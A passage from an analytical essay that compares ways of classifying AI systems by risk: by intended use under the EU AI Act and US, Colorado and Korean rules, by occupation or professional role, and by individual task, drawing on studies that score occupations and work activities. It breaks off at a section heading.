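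Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Secure Privacy expects national regulators to start from them, so a company that classifies a system differently will need to document its reasons.

#### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act contains two routes to high-risk classification. The product route applies to AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices, or that is itself such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. This route is meant for systems such as an AI component that keeps a surgical robot within safe limits.

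In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed this route. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes a product more convenient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Before the changes became law, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) had warned that the Commission's broad reading of the assessment requirement would bring in substantially more systems. The final guidelines will have to account for the new wording.

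The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. It has eight areas and 25 entries, which the table condenses.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting people by biometric data; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Admitting or assigning students; evaluating learning; assessing the right level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour |
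| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people; managing work relationships |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for public benefits and services; evaluating creditworthiness; assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance; classifying emergency calls or dispatching help |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; evaluating evidence; assessing the risk of offending; profiling people in investigations |
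| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; assessing the risk that a person poses; helping to examine visa, asylum and residence applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting courts or dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

The list is exhaustive, so a system that falls within one of the eight areas but matches none of the entries isn't high-risk by this route, however much harm it could do.

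#### The provider's stated purpose

A classifier matches a system to an entry by the intended purpose that the provider has stated. That purpose doesn't change with how customers later use the system. But a customer who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's legal obligations.

Classifying by intended use is awkward for general-purpose products, because their providers could avoid the high-risk class by describing no specific purpose. The European Commission tries to prevent this in the draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it.

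Suppose the vendor of the clinic's assistant advertises it for "any paperwork in any organisation". A city benefits office could easily use it to assess applications, which is a listed use. Under the draft, the assistant would probably be high-risk, even though the clinic only books appointments with it. A competitor could sell the same software as an appointment scheduler, with clear limits in all its documents, and stay out of the high-risk class.

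This rule makes the list harder to evade, but it also makes a product's class depend heavily on its marketing. Read literally, the rule could cover many of the general assistants now on sale, most of which people use for harmless things. Providers would have a good reason to write narrower descriptions, but their customers might not use the products more narrowly as a result.

#### Human review doesn't lower the class

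A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who checks its output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for or the area in which people use it. Human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk class, so it would be odd if promising it were enough to avoid that classification.

The provider has to classify the system before it goes on sale, when it can't know whether a customer will have a nurse to reconcile laboratory results, or whether she will still read carefully after the thousandth one. Ignoring the reviewer is a reasonable precaution for a provider that knows the use but not the workplace. The drawback is that a clinic with excellent checks and a clinic with none start in the same class. That looks wrong if the class is supposed to measure expected harm, because the nurse in the clinic example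 prevented most of it.

#### The Article 6(3) filter

Some systems fall under a listed use but perform only a minor task within it. Article 6(3) lets providers take such a system out of the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as more or less useful |
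| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding unusual results among completed benefit checks, for an official to review | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

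The conditions are meant to identify systems that don't materially influence a decision. The European Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it doesn't ask for a separate assessment of whether a qualifying system could still do serious harm. The provider decides for itself whether its system meets the conditions, and must register the system if it does.

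The condition about finished human work can require fine distinctions. It would cover software that makes an official's letter clearer without changing what the letter decides. But software that turned "you must repay €900" into "you may have to repay some money" would change how the reader understands their legal position, and the Commission says that an improvement must not change that position. A provider has to decide beforehand which of the two its product does, though the same product might do both at different times.

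Some of the Commission's own examples are harder to accept. The draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who grants or denies healthcare benefits, because it only summarises and because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A bad summary will do little harm if the case handler does this. But an office buys a summariser to save reading time, and when the summary leaves out a diagnosis, a busy case handler may not know which report to open.

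Similarly, a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant qualifies for the exemption insofar as the case handler is present and can check the summary. Human review affects the tool's class here because it helps to show that the tool's task is minor. The Commission allows this use of human review in principle, but in these examples the exemption depends heavily on a check that the provider can't enforce.

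The filter has one exception, for profiling. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count. In the draft's example, a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions could pass the filter, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

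A provider also can't use the filter to exempt a high-risk system by splitting it into small parts that look harmless, because the Commission assesses combined systems as a whole.

#### When the rules start

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

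These delays slightly weaken the argument about planning. Companies have known since 2024 which uses are on the list, but until recently they had no harmonised standard to build to, and the starting date was postponed just before it arrived. A provider that lawfully sold the first unit of a system before a cut-off date can also usually keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Providers of systems with identical uses may therefore have different duties for years, depending on when each design first reached the market.

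### American and Korean versions

Other governments also classify AI by its use, but they give more weight to the effect of the particular decision. In the United States, memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office (2025) covers AI that federal agencies use. It defines a use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system with a listed use doesn't meet the definition.

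Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 that also covers private companies, and postponed its start the following year. Under the 2024 text, a system is high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets something such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. A company therefore has to assess how much the system's output counts in the decision, a question the EU leaves mostly to the filter.

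South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies an AI system as "high-impact" if it may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area such as energy, health care, hiring or loan screening. A company can ask the science ministry whether its system qualifies.

All three leave more to judgement than the EU's list does. They are better suited to a tool whose importance varies between offices, because a bank that follows a score automatically may get a different classification from one that barely looks at it. But a vendor can't be sure of the classification until it knows its customers. The EU's list is easier to apply early but more likely to be wrong about a particular customer.

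### Tariff codes, sanctions lists and consent forms

In its ordinary form, none of the three routine tasks described earlier is on the EU's list.

No entry in Annex III mentions customs classification. Law enforcement is the closest area, but it covers only systems used by or on behalf of police and similar authorities. An importer that assigns tariff codes to its own goods acts for itself, even though the law requires it to file a customs declaration.

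Customs authorities also mostly fall outside the law enforcement entries. Recital 59, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes AI used for administrative work by tax and customs authorities. The European Commission applies this exclusion to work on duties and tariffs, and to software that helps officers judge whether a shipment is likely to break import rules. Such software evaluates goods rather than people, so it isn't profiling either. The entries do apply if an authority uses AI to investigate crimes and the use matches one of the five, for instance because the system profiles people suspected of smuggling.

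An importer could use a system that gets fewer than half of its ten-digit codes right, as the best one did in Lan and colleagues' test, without taking on any high-risk duties. A system that got 99% right would be in the same class, because its use would be the same. This is defensible if the concern is health, safety and rights, since the harm from most wrong codes is financial. It is harder to defend for the anaesthetic tattoo cream in Zhang and colleagues' data, where a wrong code could keep a medicine from the regulator who should check it.

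**Sanctions lists.** The closest entry for a bank is the one on creditworthiness. Anti-money-laundering checks are outside this entry as long as they don't evaluate creditworthiness, so they don't need its exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission says that the exception doesn't cover systems for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, because other EU laws regulate that work and it isn't about financial fraud. A system intended both to run these checks and to evaluate creditworthiness may be high-risk if the two functions are linked.

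The draft doesn't discuss sanctions screening separately, but the same reasoning should apply, since matching a name against a list doesn't assess whether the customer will repay a loan. The law enforcement entries don't cover customer screening either, because a company that screens customers to meet its own legal obligations isn't acting on behalf of the police. Recital 59 also excludes the administrative work of financial intelligence units, the public bodies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions.

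This leaves an odd gap in the treatment of bank accounts, which the Commission counts as an essential private service. An AI system that refuses somebody an account because it rates them a poor credit risk is high-risk, but one that refuses them because their name resembles a trafficker's is not, although the person loses just as much. Under the 2024 wording of Colorado's law, the second refusal could count as a consequential decision about a financial service, because the test is based on what the customer loses.

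**Consent forms.** The entry on public benefits and services can cover access to health care, but a consent form doesn't determine whether a patient is eligible for an operation. The remaining route to high-risk status is through product law. EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, which would also make an AI version high-risk. The Article 6(3) filter couldn't exempt it, because that filter applies only to Annex III.

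A tool that simplifies the language of a surgeon's form, or writes a standard form from the name of an operation, probably has no medical purpose in this sense. But if a vendor advertises a tool that reads a patient's records and calculates that person's chance of each complication, that is much closer to prediction, and the tool could well be a medical device.

The better tool may therefore fall into the heavier class. Only the tool that reads the records has much chance of helping a surgeon meet the *Montgomery* test, yet a cruder product that leaves out an important risk could reach hospitals without triggering any high-risk duties. The rule has some logic, because surgeons may rely more on a personalised prediction than on a template. But it also gives a hospital that wants to avoid the compliance work a reason to choose the template.

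### Harms that the list leaves out

A list covers only the harms that somebody thought of, but legislators can change it. The European Commission is supposed to review Annex III every year and can add uses through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. It can also remove uses and change the conditions of the filter. After apps that produce fake nude images of real people became widespread, the European Parliament and Council added them to the Act's separate list of prohibited practices, in the same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules.

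The Commission's power to amend Annex III is limited, though. Under Article 7, it can add a use only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. It could perhaps add sanctions screening under essential services, because false matches can cause people to lose their bank accounts. Consent forms would fit less naturally. An importer's tariff codes belong to none of the eight areas, so covering them would almost certainly require a new law.

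The Commission will also have the least evidence about the uses it left out. Providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the maker of an unlisted consent tool has no such duty under the Act. If the tool repeatedly omits a complication, each hospital may treat the omission as its own mistake, and perhaps nobody will notice the pattern that would justify an amendment.

Defenders of the list can also point out that other laws already cover these tasks. Customs penalties, sanctions liability and the surgeon's duty to disclose risks all apply whether a person or a language model did the work. Adding high-risk duties could mean doing similar paperwork twice. The Commission cites other EU legislation as one reason for treating anti-money-laundering systems separately from fraud detection.

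EU lawmakers passed the AI Act partly because they thought older laws weren't enough. The European Commission argues on its page about the Act that existing legislation gives some protection but doesn't address the specific challenges of AI. For instance, people often can't find out why a system made a decision, so they may struggle to show that it treated them unfairly.

The reply is stronger when a mistake harms whoever chose the tool. An importer that chooses a poor tariff tool risks penalties, and a bank that misses a listed customer risks a fine, so both have strong reasons to test their software even if it isn't classified as high-risk. A person whom a bank wrongly turns away, or a patient whose form leaves out a risk, didn't choose the tool and may never learn of its mistake. If they do find out, they may still get nothing, like most of the people in the TransUnion case and the families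 who sued over the SUPPORT trial. The case for leaving a use off the list is therefore fairly strong for tariff codes but much weaker for consent forms and false sanctions matches.

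## The case for classifying by occupation or role

Classifying AI by role uses judgements that governments and professions made about how strictly to regulate a job, long before anyone tried to automate it. A deployment gets the class that suits the job whose work it shares or takes over. In the United States, for example, a person who assigns tariff codes for a client needs a government licence, which requires passing an exam and a background check. Software that works as a customs broker therefore starts in a stricter class than software that works as a receptionist. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, attaches no high-risk duties to software that assigns tariff codes.

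Knowing the role also helps show whether anyone would catch a mistake, a part of risk that the sector mostly doesn't reveal. A role usually comes with training, a supervisor and someone accountable for the result. The organisation already has these in place, and its staff know who is supposed to check whose work.

### Duties that come with a job

eCFR's *Customs Brokers*, the US government's online text of the rules, defines "customs business" to include classifying goods, valuing them and preparing documents for customs officials. An individual who wants a licence must be a US citizen, at least 21 and of good moral character, and must have scored 75% or more on an exam in the previous three years. Officials take the applicant's fingerprints and look into their finances and business integrity. Anyone who intentionally does the work without a required licence is liable for a penalty on each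 transaction.

The part of the customs broker rules that best suits AI covers a broker's employees, who don't need their own licences. The broker must exercise "responsible supervision and control", which includes ensuring that employees provide substantially the same quality of service that the broker must provide. To judge this, customs officials may consider the employees' training and instructions, the volume of business, the share of filings that customs rejects, and how often a licensed broker audits the work. eCFR's *License and permit required* also makes the broker "strictly responsible" for what authorised employees do within the scope of their jobs.

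Most of this could apply to software with few changes. A brokerage could track how often customs rejects its AI tool's filings, have a licensed broker audit a sample every week, and hire more brokers as the volume grows. A regulator who put the tool in the broker's class wouldn't have to design these checks from scratch.

*Decision making and consent*, guidance from the UK's General Medical Council, lets a doctor delegate part of the consent process, such as explaining an operation in detail. The delegate must be competent, know the benefits, harms and alternatives, and agree to refer back to the doctor when necessary. The doctor remains responsible for ensuring that the patient has the right information, has had time to consider it and has consented before treatment starts. If hospitals treated an AI drafting tool like a junior colleague, the surgeon would be responsible for any risk the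 tool left out.

The guidance also tells doctors what to weigh before they delegate, including how uncertain the outcome is and whether anything about the patient's condition is unusual. This is an advantage over a fixed list of uses because a surgeon can let an assistant draft the form for a routine hernia repair but write the form for a rare tumour herself, without waiting for a legislature to distinguish the two.

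But rules about roles track legal decisions about whose job something is, as well as harm. Justia's *Shinal v. Toms M.D. (majority)* summarises a 2017 case in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that physicians can't delegate the duty to inform a patient. A jury therefore couldn't count what a surgeon's qualified staff had told the patient. In June 2021 the state changed the law so that physicians could delegate the job again, according to *Back to 2017*, a note by the law firm Stevens & Lee. A nurse who explained an operation well in 2019 presumably did the patient as much good as one who did so in 2022, although the law on whose job it was had changed.

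### AI agents with job roles

Some companies already manage AI agents roughly as they manage staff. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform on which each "AI coworker" has its own identity, explicit permissions and guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports that the guardrails are meant for regulated environments. The clinic could use such a platform to give a scheduling agent the same access as a new receptionist, who can see the calendar but not laboratory results.

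Government specialists are also building on the systems that organisations use for employees. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), focuses on adapting existing identity and access standards to agents rather than writing new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. This is a practical argument for classifying by role, since IT departments already know how to grant, log and withdraw an employee's access.

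However, a role tends to carry more access than any one task needs. NIST describes broad, role-based entitlements as a persistent obstacle to "least privilege", the principle that users should get only the access their work requires. Excess access may matter more for an agent than for a secretary, because an agent can open more patient records in a day. The NIST draft could lead organisations towards attribute-based access control, which grants or denies each request based on details such as who is asking and for which record.

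Permissions also limit what an agent can reach, but an agent with little access can still produce harmful output. A tool that assigns tariff codes, for example, may need nothing more sensitive than a product description and the tariff schedule, but a wrong code can be very expensive.

An agent's job title may not describe its work well either. *Who Delegates to AI* (2026) examines agent "skills" that people share on the code-publishing site GitHub, and treats each as a specification for a discrete task. An organisation could combine a dozen of these skills in an agent and call it a paralegal, though no human paralegal does that combination of work.

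### Problems with licensing software

Customs officials can learn a fair amount about a person from the broker exam, because somebody who can answer hard questions about tariff law can probably also handle an ordinary shipment of chairs. That inference is weaker for AI, whose abilities are more uneven, so a model that passed the exam might still make mistakes that no broker would. Brokers also have a reason to be careful that software lacks, since they can lose their licence and livelihood. That threat has to fall on the person supervising the software, who may be responsible for far more work than any group of employees could produce.

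US customs officials have ruled on when an AI tool is doing a broker's job. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, a trade-law report, describes a January 2026 ruling on an online platform that had no broker's licence. Importers entered a product's name, material and use, and the platform's AI tool suggested tariff codes. US Customs and Border Protection allowed the tool to suggest the first six digits as general information unconnected to an actual import. But it decided that suggesting eight or ten digits to customers who had hired a broker through the platform was customs business.

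This boundary is sensible for the broker's role because it separates general information from help with a particular declaration, but it is a poor guide to harm. Cosmetics and medicines differ in the first two digits of their codes, so a six-digit suggestion is enough to put the anaesthetic tattoo cream in the wrong chapter. In Lan and colleagues' test, about seven in ten of the best system's wrong codes had an error in the first six digits, which an unlicensed tool is allowed to supply.

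Licensing can also exclude the people who know the product best. Business Law Today's *Customs Business Confusion* points out that the manufacturer usually has the detailed knowledge needed to find the right code. Yet customs officials ruled in 2022 that it would be unlawful for a supplier to provide a code.

### Scoring the risk of whole occupations

Most jobs do not require a licence, so a general role-based scheme would need another way to rank them. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* (2026), Chawla, Singh and colleagues tried to measure the risk of using language models in 27 computer occupations. They had six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each of the 609 tasks that O\*NET lists for these jobs.

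Each model gave two ratings from 0 to 5, both comparing an expert using a language model with an expert working alone. The risk rating measured how much harm the language model could add. A task that wasn't safety-critical got 0, a task whose problems an expert could easily detect or fix got 2 or less, and a task with serious problems that were hard to detect got 4 or more. The reward rating measured how much time or money the language model would save, minus the effort of checking its work.

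Chawla and colleagues averaged the six models' ratings for each task and then combined the tasks into a score for the occupation:

occupation's risk = sum of (task's risk × task's weight) ÷ sum of the weights

A task's weight is its importance to the job multiplied by its relevance and its frequency, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a job has two tasks, both with an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 1. The common task has a frequency of 0.8 and a risk of 1, and the rare task has a frequency of 0.1 and a risk of 5. Their weights are 0.72 and 0.09, so the job's risk is the weighted average (0.72 × 1 + 0.09 × 5) ÷ 0.81, or about 1.4. The job looks safe even though one of its tasks has the highest possible risk rating.

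Giving rare tasks less weight is reasonable because they have fewer chances to go wrong, but the rating scale is too short to offset that lower weight when a rare task can do far more harm. In the clinic example, an uncaught mistake with a laboratory result did 10,000 times as much harm as a wasted trip, but a rating of 5 counts for only five times as much as a rating of 1. Even if a class should be based on the average task rather than the worst one, a good average would need a longer scale.

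The occupations came out quite far apart, as these five show.

| Occupation | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information security engineers | 3.46 | 4.16 |
| Health informatics specialists | 3.71 | 3.58 |
| Software developers | 3.89 | 2.99 |
| Document management specialists | 3.74 | 2.69 |
| Video game designers | 3.91 | 1.50 |

The first and last rows have the highest and lowest risk scores of all 27 occupations. Risk exceeded reward in only five occupations, four in security or digital forensics and one in blockchain engineering. This is decent evidence that job titles are informative about risk. If a company knew only that one agent would work with its security engineers and another with its game designers, it would be right to check the first more carefully.

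#### Differences inside one job

A job title doesn't show how risk varies between tasks, though. Document management specialists have a fairly low average risk, but one of their tasks is security surveillance over how an organisation copies, distributes and stores documents, and its risk is clearly higher than its reward. That task ranks eighth of the job's 23 by weight, so it isn't marginal. Telecommunications engineering specialists have an average risk of 2.87, and one of their most heavily weighted tasks, reviewing requests to modify a system, also has a higher risk than reward.

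A job's average score can also be too high for some of its tasks. Software developers average 2.99, but writing project reports and correspondence scores 1.83. A company that classified its developers' AI tools by the job's average would check status reports too closely and some of the riskier work too little. Partly for this reason, other studies, such as *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), score individual work activities.

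#### How far to trust the scores

The six models' risk ratings differed considerably. Averaged over all 609 tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3-80B rated risk at 2.22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it at 3.63. That gap is more than half the difference between the ratings for game designers and security engineers. The ranking of occupations may still be fairly stable, but a rule that classified every job above 3 as high-risk would depend heavily on which model did the rating.

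Chawla and colleagues also asked six experts in the field to review 90 of the tasks. The experts agreed with the risk scores 92.6% of the time and with the reward scores 97.2%. But before giving their opinion, they saw the models' average scores and a summary of the explanations the models generated. Somebody who reads a plausible explanation for a score of 3.2 will probably agree with it, and might also have agreed with 2.5 or 4. The result shows that the experts found few of the scores unreasonable, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen similar ones themselves.

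They also compared 144 of the tasks with an earlier survey of workers. Tasks that workers described as needing more expertise or involving more uncertainty tended to have a lower net gain (reward minus risk). This comparison is useful because the workers hadn't seen the models' ratings, but it doesn't test the risk scores separately, and neither check counted actual mistakes or their consequences.

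#### Health care and law

In an appendix, Chawla and colleagues extended the scoring to 108 occupations in health care and law, and risk exceeded reward in 99 of them. They describe the other nine as mainly administrative and support roles, which might suggest that paperwork in hospitals and law firms is low-stakes.

The scores support that reading for only some of the nine. Pharmacy aides, dispensing opticians, dietetic technicians, music therapists and speech-language pathology assistants all have risk scores below 3. But paralegals score 3.41, medical transcriptionists 3.39, title examiners 3.30 and patient representatives 3.21. The models rated AI as riskier in medical transcription than in the work of dental hygienists (2.96) or phlebotomists, who draw blood (2.92). These four higher-risk jobs are among the exceptions because their rewards are even higher, at 3.62 or more. They consist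 largely of reading and writing, where a language model saves a lot of time.

Histology technicians, who prepare tissue samples, have the lowest risk score of the 108 jobs, at 1.90. Their risk still exceeds their reward, as it does in 99 of the jobs, because a language model would save them so little time that their reward is only 1.27. A regulator who assigned classes by comparing risk with reward would treat histology technicians more strictly than paralegals. The comparison might help a hospital decide where AI is worth buying, but it doesn't measure the stakes.

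The ratings may also understate the stakes in the five low-scoring jobs. A pharmacy aide might spend most of the day on stock and customers and only a few minutes entering prescriptions, so an average would mostly reflect the stock and customer work. The published table gives only one risk score per job, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. The prompt for the computer occupations contained four worked examples, which Chawla and colleagues took from other fields so that the models wouldn't see any answers in advance. One was a pharmacist's advice on drug interactions, rated 5 for risk. If they kept that example when scoring health care, it could have raised the clinical scores.

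### An earlier dispute about jobs and tasks

Economists faced a similar problem in predicting which jobs computers would take over. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could do each of 702 US occupations, and concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn then looked at the tasks inside those occupations. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that the share at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% (9% is the better-known figure) across OECD countries.

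The estimates differ so much because a job that looks easy to automate often includes some work that isn't. A bookkeeper may spend the morning entering invoices and the afternoon persuading a client to pay. A study that gives the whole occupation a single label can class it as automatable because of the invoice entry alone.

These figures measure automation, not harm. A job could be easy to automate and harmless when the software fails, or hard to automate and dangerous, so the 47% is not the share of jobs in which AI is unsafe. But the choice between jobs and tasks changed the estimate by a factor of three to five, and there is no obvious reason why ratings of harm would be less sensitive to it.

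Researchers still use occupation-level estimates, partly because governments publish employment and wage data by occupation. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched Frey and Osborne's estimates with US employment and wage data for 2019 to 2024. A regulator who wanted to know how many people work alongside a given class of AI would have the same reason to start with occupations.

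### Tariff codes, sanctions lists and consent forms by role

A role-based scheme would probably put tariff classification in a strict class when a broker does it for a client. But an importer and its regular employees need no licence to classify the importer's own goods. If the scheme followed the licensing rules, the same software assigning the same code to the same shipment could be in a strict class at the brokerage and a light one at the importer.

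The difference exists because a client can't easily judge a broker's work and needs protection from a bad one, whereas an importer that makes its own mistakes pays its own penalties. But the customs authority loses the same duty whoever makes the mistake, and the misclassified tattoo cream poses the same risk to the customer who buys it.

Classifying by role works less well for sanctions screening. If an AI tool helps a bank's analyst clear alerts, a scheme could classify it by the analyst's job and level of supervision. But when Apple's screening tool missed SIS, it raised no alert for an analyst to clear. Classifying by the analyst's role would concentrate the checks on false alarms, which a person already reviews.

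For consent forms, the class would depend on whose work the tool appears to share. A tool used by an obstetrician would be in a very strict class, since obstetricians and gynaecologists have a risk score of 4.50 in Chawla and colleagues' table. If a medical secretary used it to prepare the same form, the class would probably be much lower. Medical secretaries aren't in the table, because O\*NET groups them with office workers rather than health workers. A hospital could then lower the class by moving the drafting from the obstetrician to the secretary, even though the patient would get the same form, including any omissions.

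The scheme works better if the class depends on who is responsible for the result rather than who does the work. The consent form would then stay in the surgeon's class, and a broker couldn't lower the class of a tariff code by giving the work to an unlicensed assistant. But one person is usually responsible for many tasks. If the clinic's office manager is responsible for everything the secretaries do, ordering printer paper and forwarding laboratory results would again be in the same class.

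## The case for classifying by task

Classifying by task lets the clinic check only the tasks where an error would do serious harm, whereas a single class for the whole assistant would require checking both tasks or neither. In the clinic example, which uses invented figures, the assistant makes 80 bookings and forwards 20 laboratory results a day, and each takes two minutes to check. Without checks, the bookings cause 1.6 units of expected harm a day and the results cause 200. A nurse who checks every result and catches 19 in 20 of the misdirected ones prevents 190 units in 40 minutes. Checking every booking would take another 160 minutes and prevent at most 1.6 units.

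### AI enters jobs one task at a time

Organisations seldom hand a whole job to AI at once. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes AI taking over portions of jobs, often the more rote work. In 52% of the work on the website for Anthropic's model Claude, people did a task with the model's help rather than handing it over completely.

Even in jobs that suit AI well, people use it for only some of the work. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) cites an analysis of Claude conversations in computer and mathematical occupations. Language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in these jobs, but people were using Claude for only 33%. A company that classified AI by job would set rules for a lot of work that people don't do with AI.

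Rules about who may do the work also vary between tasks. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three language models rate 23,850 pairings of O\*NET tasks and activities for cognitive complexity, physical difficulty, and legal or professional restrictions. They estimate that 40.2% of US labour time goes to work that is within current AI's reasoning ability, needs no physical equipment and faces no such restriction. Professional standards, legislation or the need for a morally responsible person restrict AI in another 19.6% of labour time. They left the consequences of failure to a later paper, so the 40.2% isn't an estimate of safe work. They put the cost of rerunning all the ratings at under $100, which weakens the objection that there are too many tasks to rate.

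### Scoring 2,087 work activities

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Shuyao Gao and Minghao Huang scored each of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities separately for technical feasibility and for risk, including the consequences of failure.

| Score | Technical feasibility | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person must stay involved | Not used |
| 1 | IT staff must connect the AI to older systems or hardware | Easily fixed, such as typos in a draft |
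| 2 | AI can do it with tools such as web search | Minor, such as an incorrect internal email |
| 3 | A language model can do it without tools | Moderate, such as losing one client |
| 4 | Not used | Severe, such as legal action or a major safety incident |
| 5 | Not used | Fatal, such as danger to life, a revoked licence or bankruptcy |

Four fairly small open models did the scoring, and Gao and Huang rounded the average to a whole number. They then used a table to convert each pair of scores into an automation index between 0 and 1.

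| Feasibility | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index is meant to be the probability that AI will fully take over the activity within one to three years. Gao and Huang chose the values in between by judgement and use the results to compare activities, not to make forecasts. The right-hand columns also work as a classification rule. At risk 4 the index can't exceed 0.3, because a person has to review the work and answer for it. At risk 5 it is zero, however capable the AI is.

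The activity "Prepare documentation for contracts, transactions, or regulatory compliance" includes the medical secretary's claim forms. In an invented example, the models give it a feasibility of 2, because the AI has to open files, and a risk of 3, because a mistake might lose a client. The index is then 0.5. A model that could do the work without tools would raise it to 0.7. If a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, the risk would be 4 and the index 0.3, with or without the better model.

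The example also shows a weakness of scoring activities. All 37 tasks under this activity get the same risk score, regardless of how much depends on each document. Gao and Huang removed the occupational context so that the score would describe the action rather than the job title.

The risk scale also mostly measures harm to the company. If someone loses a bank account because of a false sanctions match, the error might be rated a 3, for one lost client. A laboratory result sent to the wrong physician in the same hospital fits the example for a 2, "an incorrect internal email", even though it could harm a patient.

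#### Where experts and models disagreed

Gao and Huang asked 31 experts from the United States, China and South Korea to rate 100 of the activities. Eleven worked in technology and 20 in risk and management, including law, ethics and human resources. The evaluation was double-blind, which makes it a better test than the one by Chawla and colleagues, whose experts saw the models' scores first. The table gives the average risk scores, grouped by how much the four models had disagreed.

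| Disagreement between models | Activities | Models | Technology experts | Risk and management experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Slight | 17 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Larger | 34 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

On the most ambiguous activities, the risk and management experts gave scores 0.35 higher than the models did. Gao and Huang call the difference an "institutional premium" because, in their view, people who can be held accountable for a failure, such as by being sued or fired, rate it as more serious than models do.

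That is plausible, but people may also avoid the ends of a scale. The experts scored higher than the models where the models' average was low and lower where it was high, as we would expect if they did this. That tendency doesn't explain the 17 activities with slight disagreement, where the models' average was already above the middle and the management experts still scored them higher. So there is probably some real premium, but it may be smaller than 0.35.

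A gap of that size can change an activity's class. If the four models give risk scores of 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average is 3.25, which rounds to 3. Adding 0.35 raises it to 3.6, which rounds to 4, so the cap applies.

Gao and Huang decided not to raise the models' risk scores, arguing that the table already penalises high risk and that higher scores would count the same reluctance twice. This makes sense for predicting what companies will automate, but less sense for a safety rule. If the experts know about harms that the models' scores don't reflect, those scores are too low, and a cap that starts at 4 won't apply to an activity wrongly scored as a 3.

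The ranking of occupations hardly changed under a stricter and a looser version of the table (the rank correlations were above 0.98). But both versions used the same risk scores, so this doesn't show whether the scores are right. The models' risk scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.53 to 0.57, depending on the group of experts. That is enough to make the models useful for a first draft of a classification, but somebody who knows the work should check the activities near the cap.

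### What could go wrong in each task

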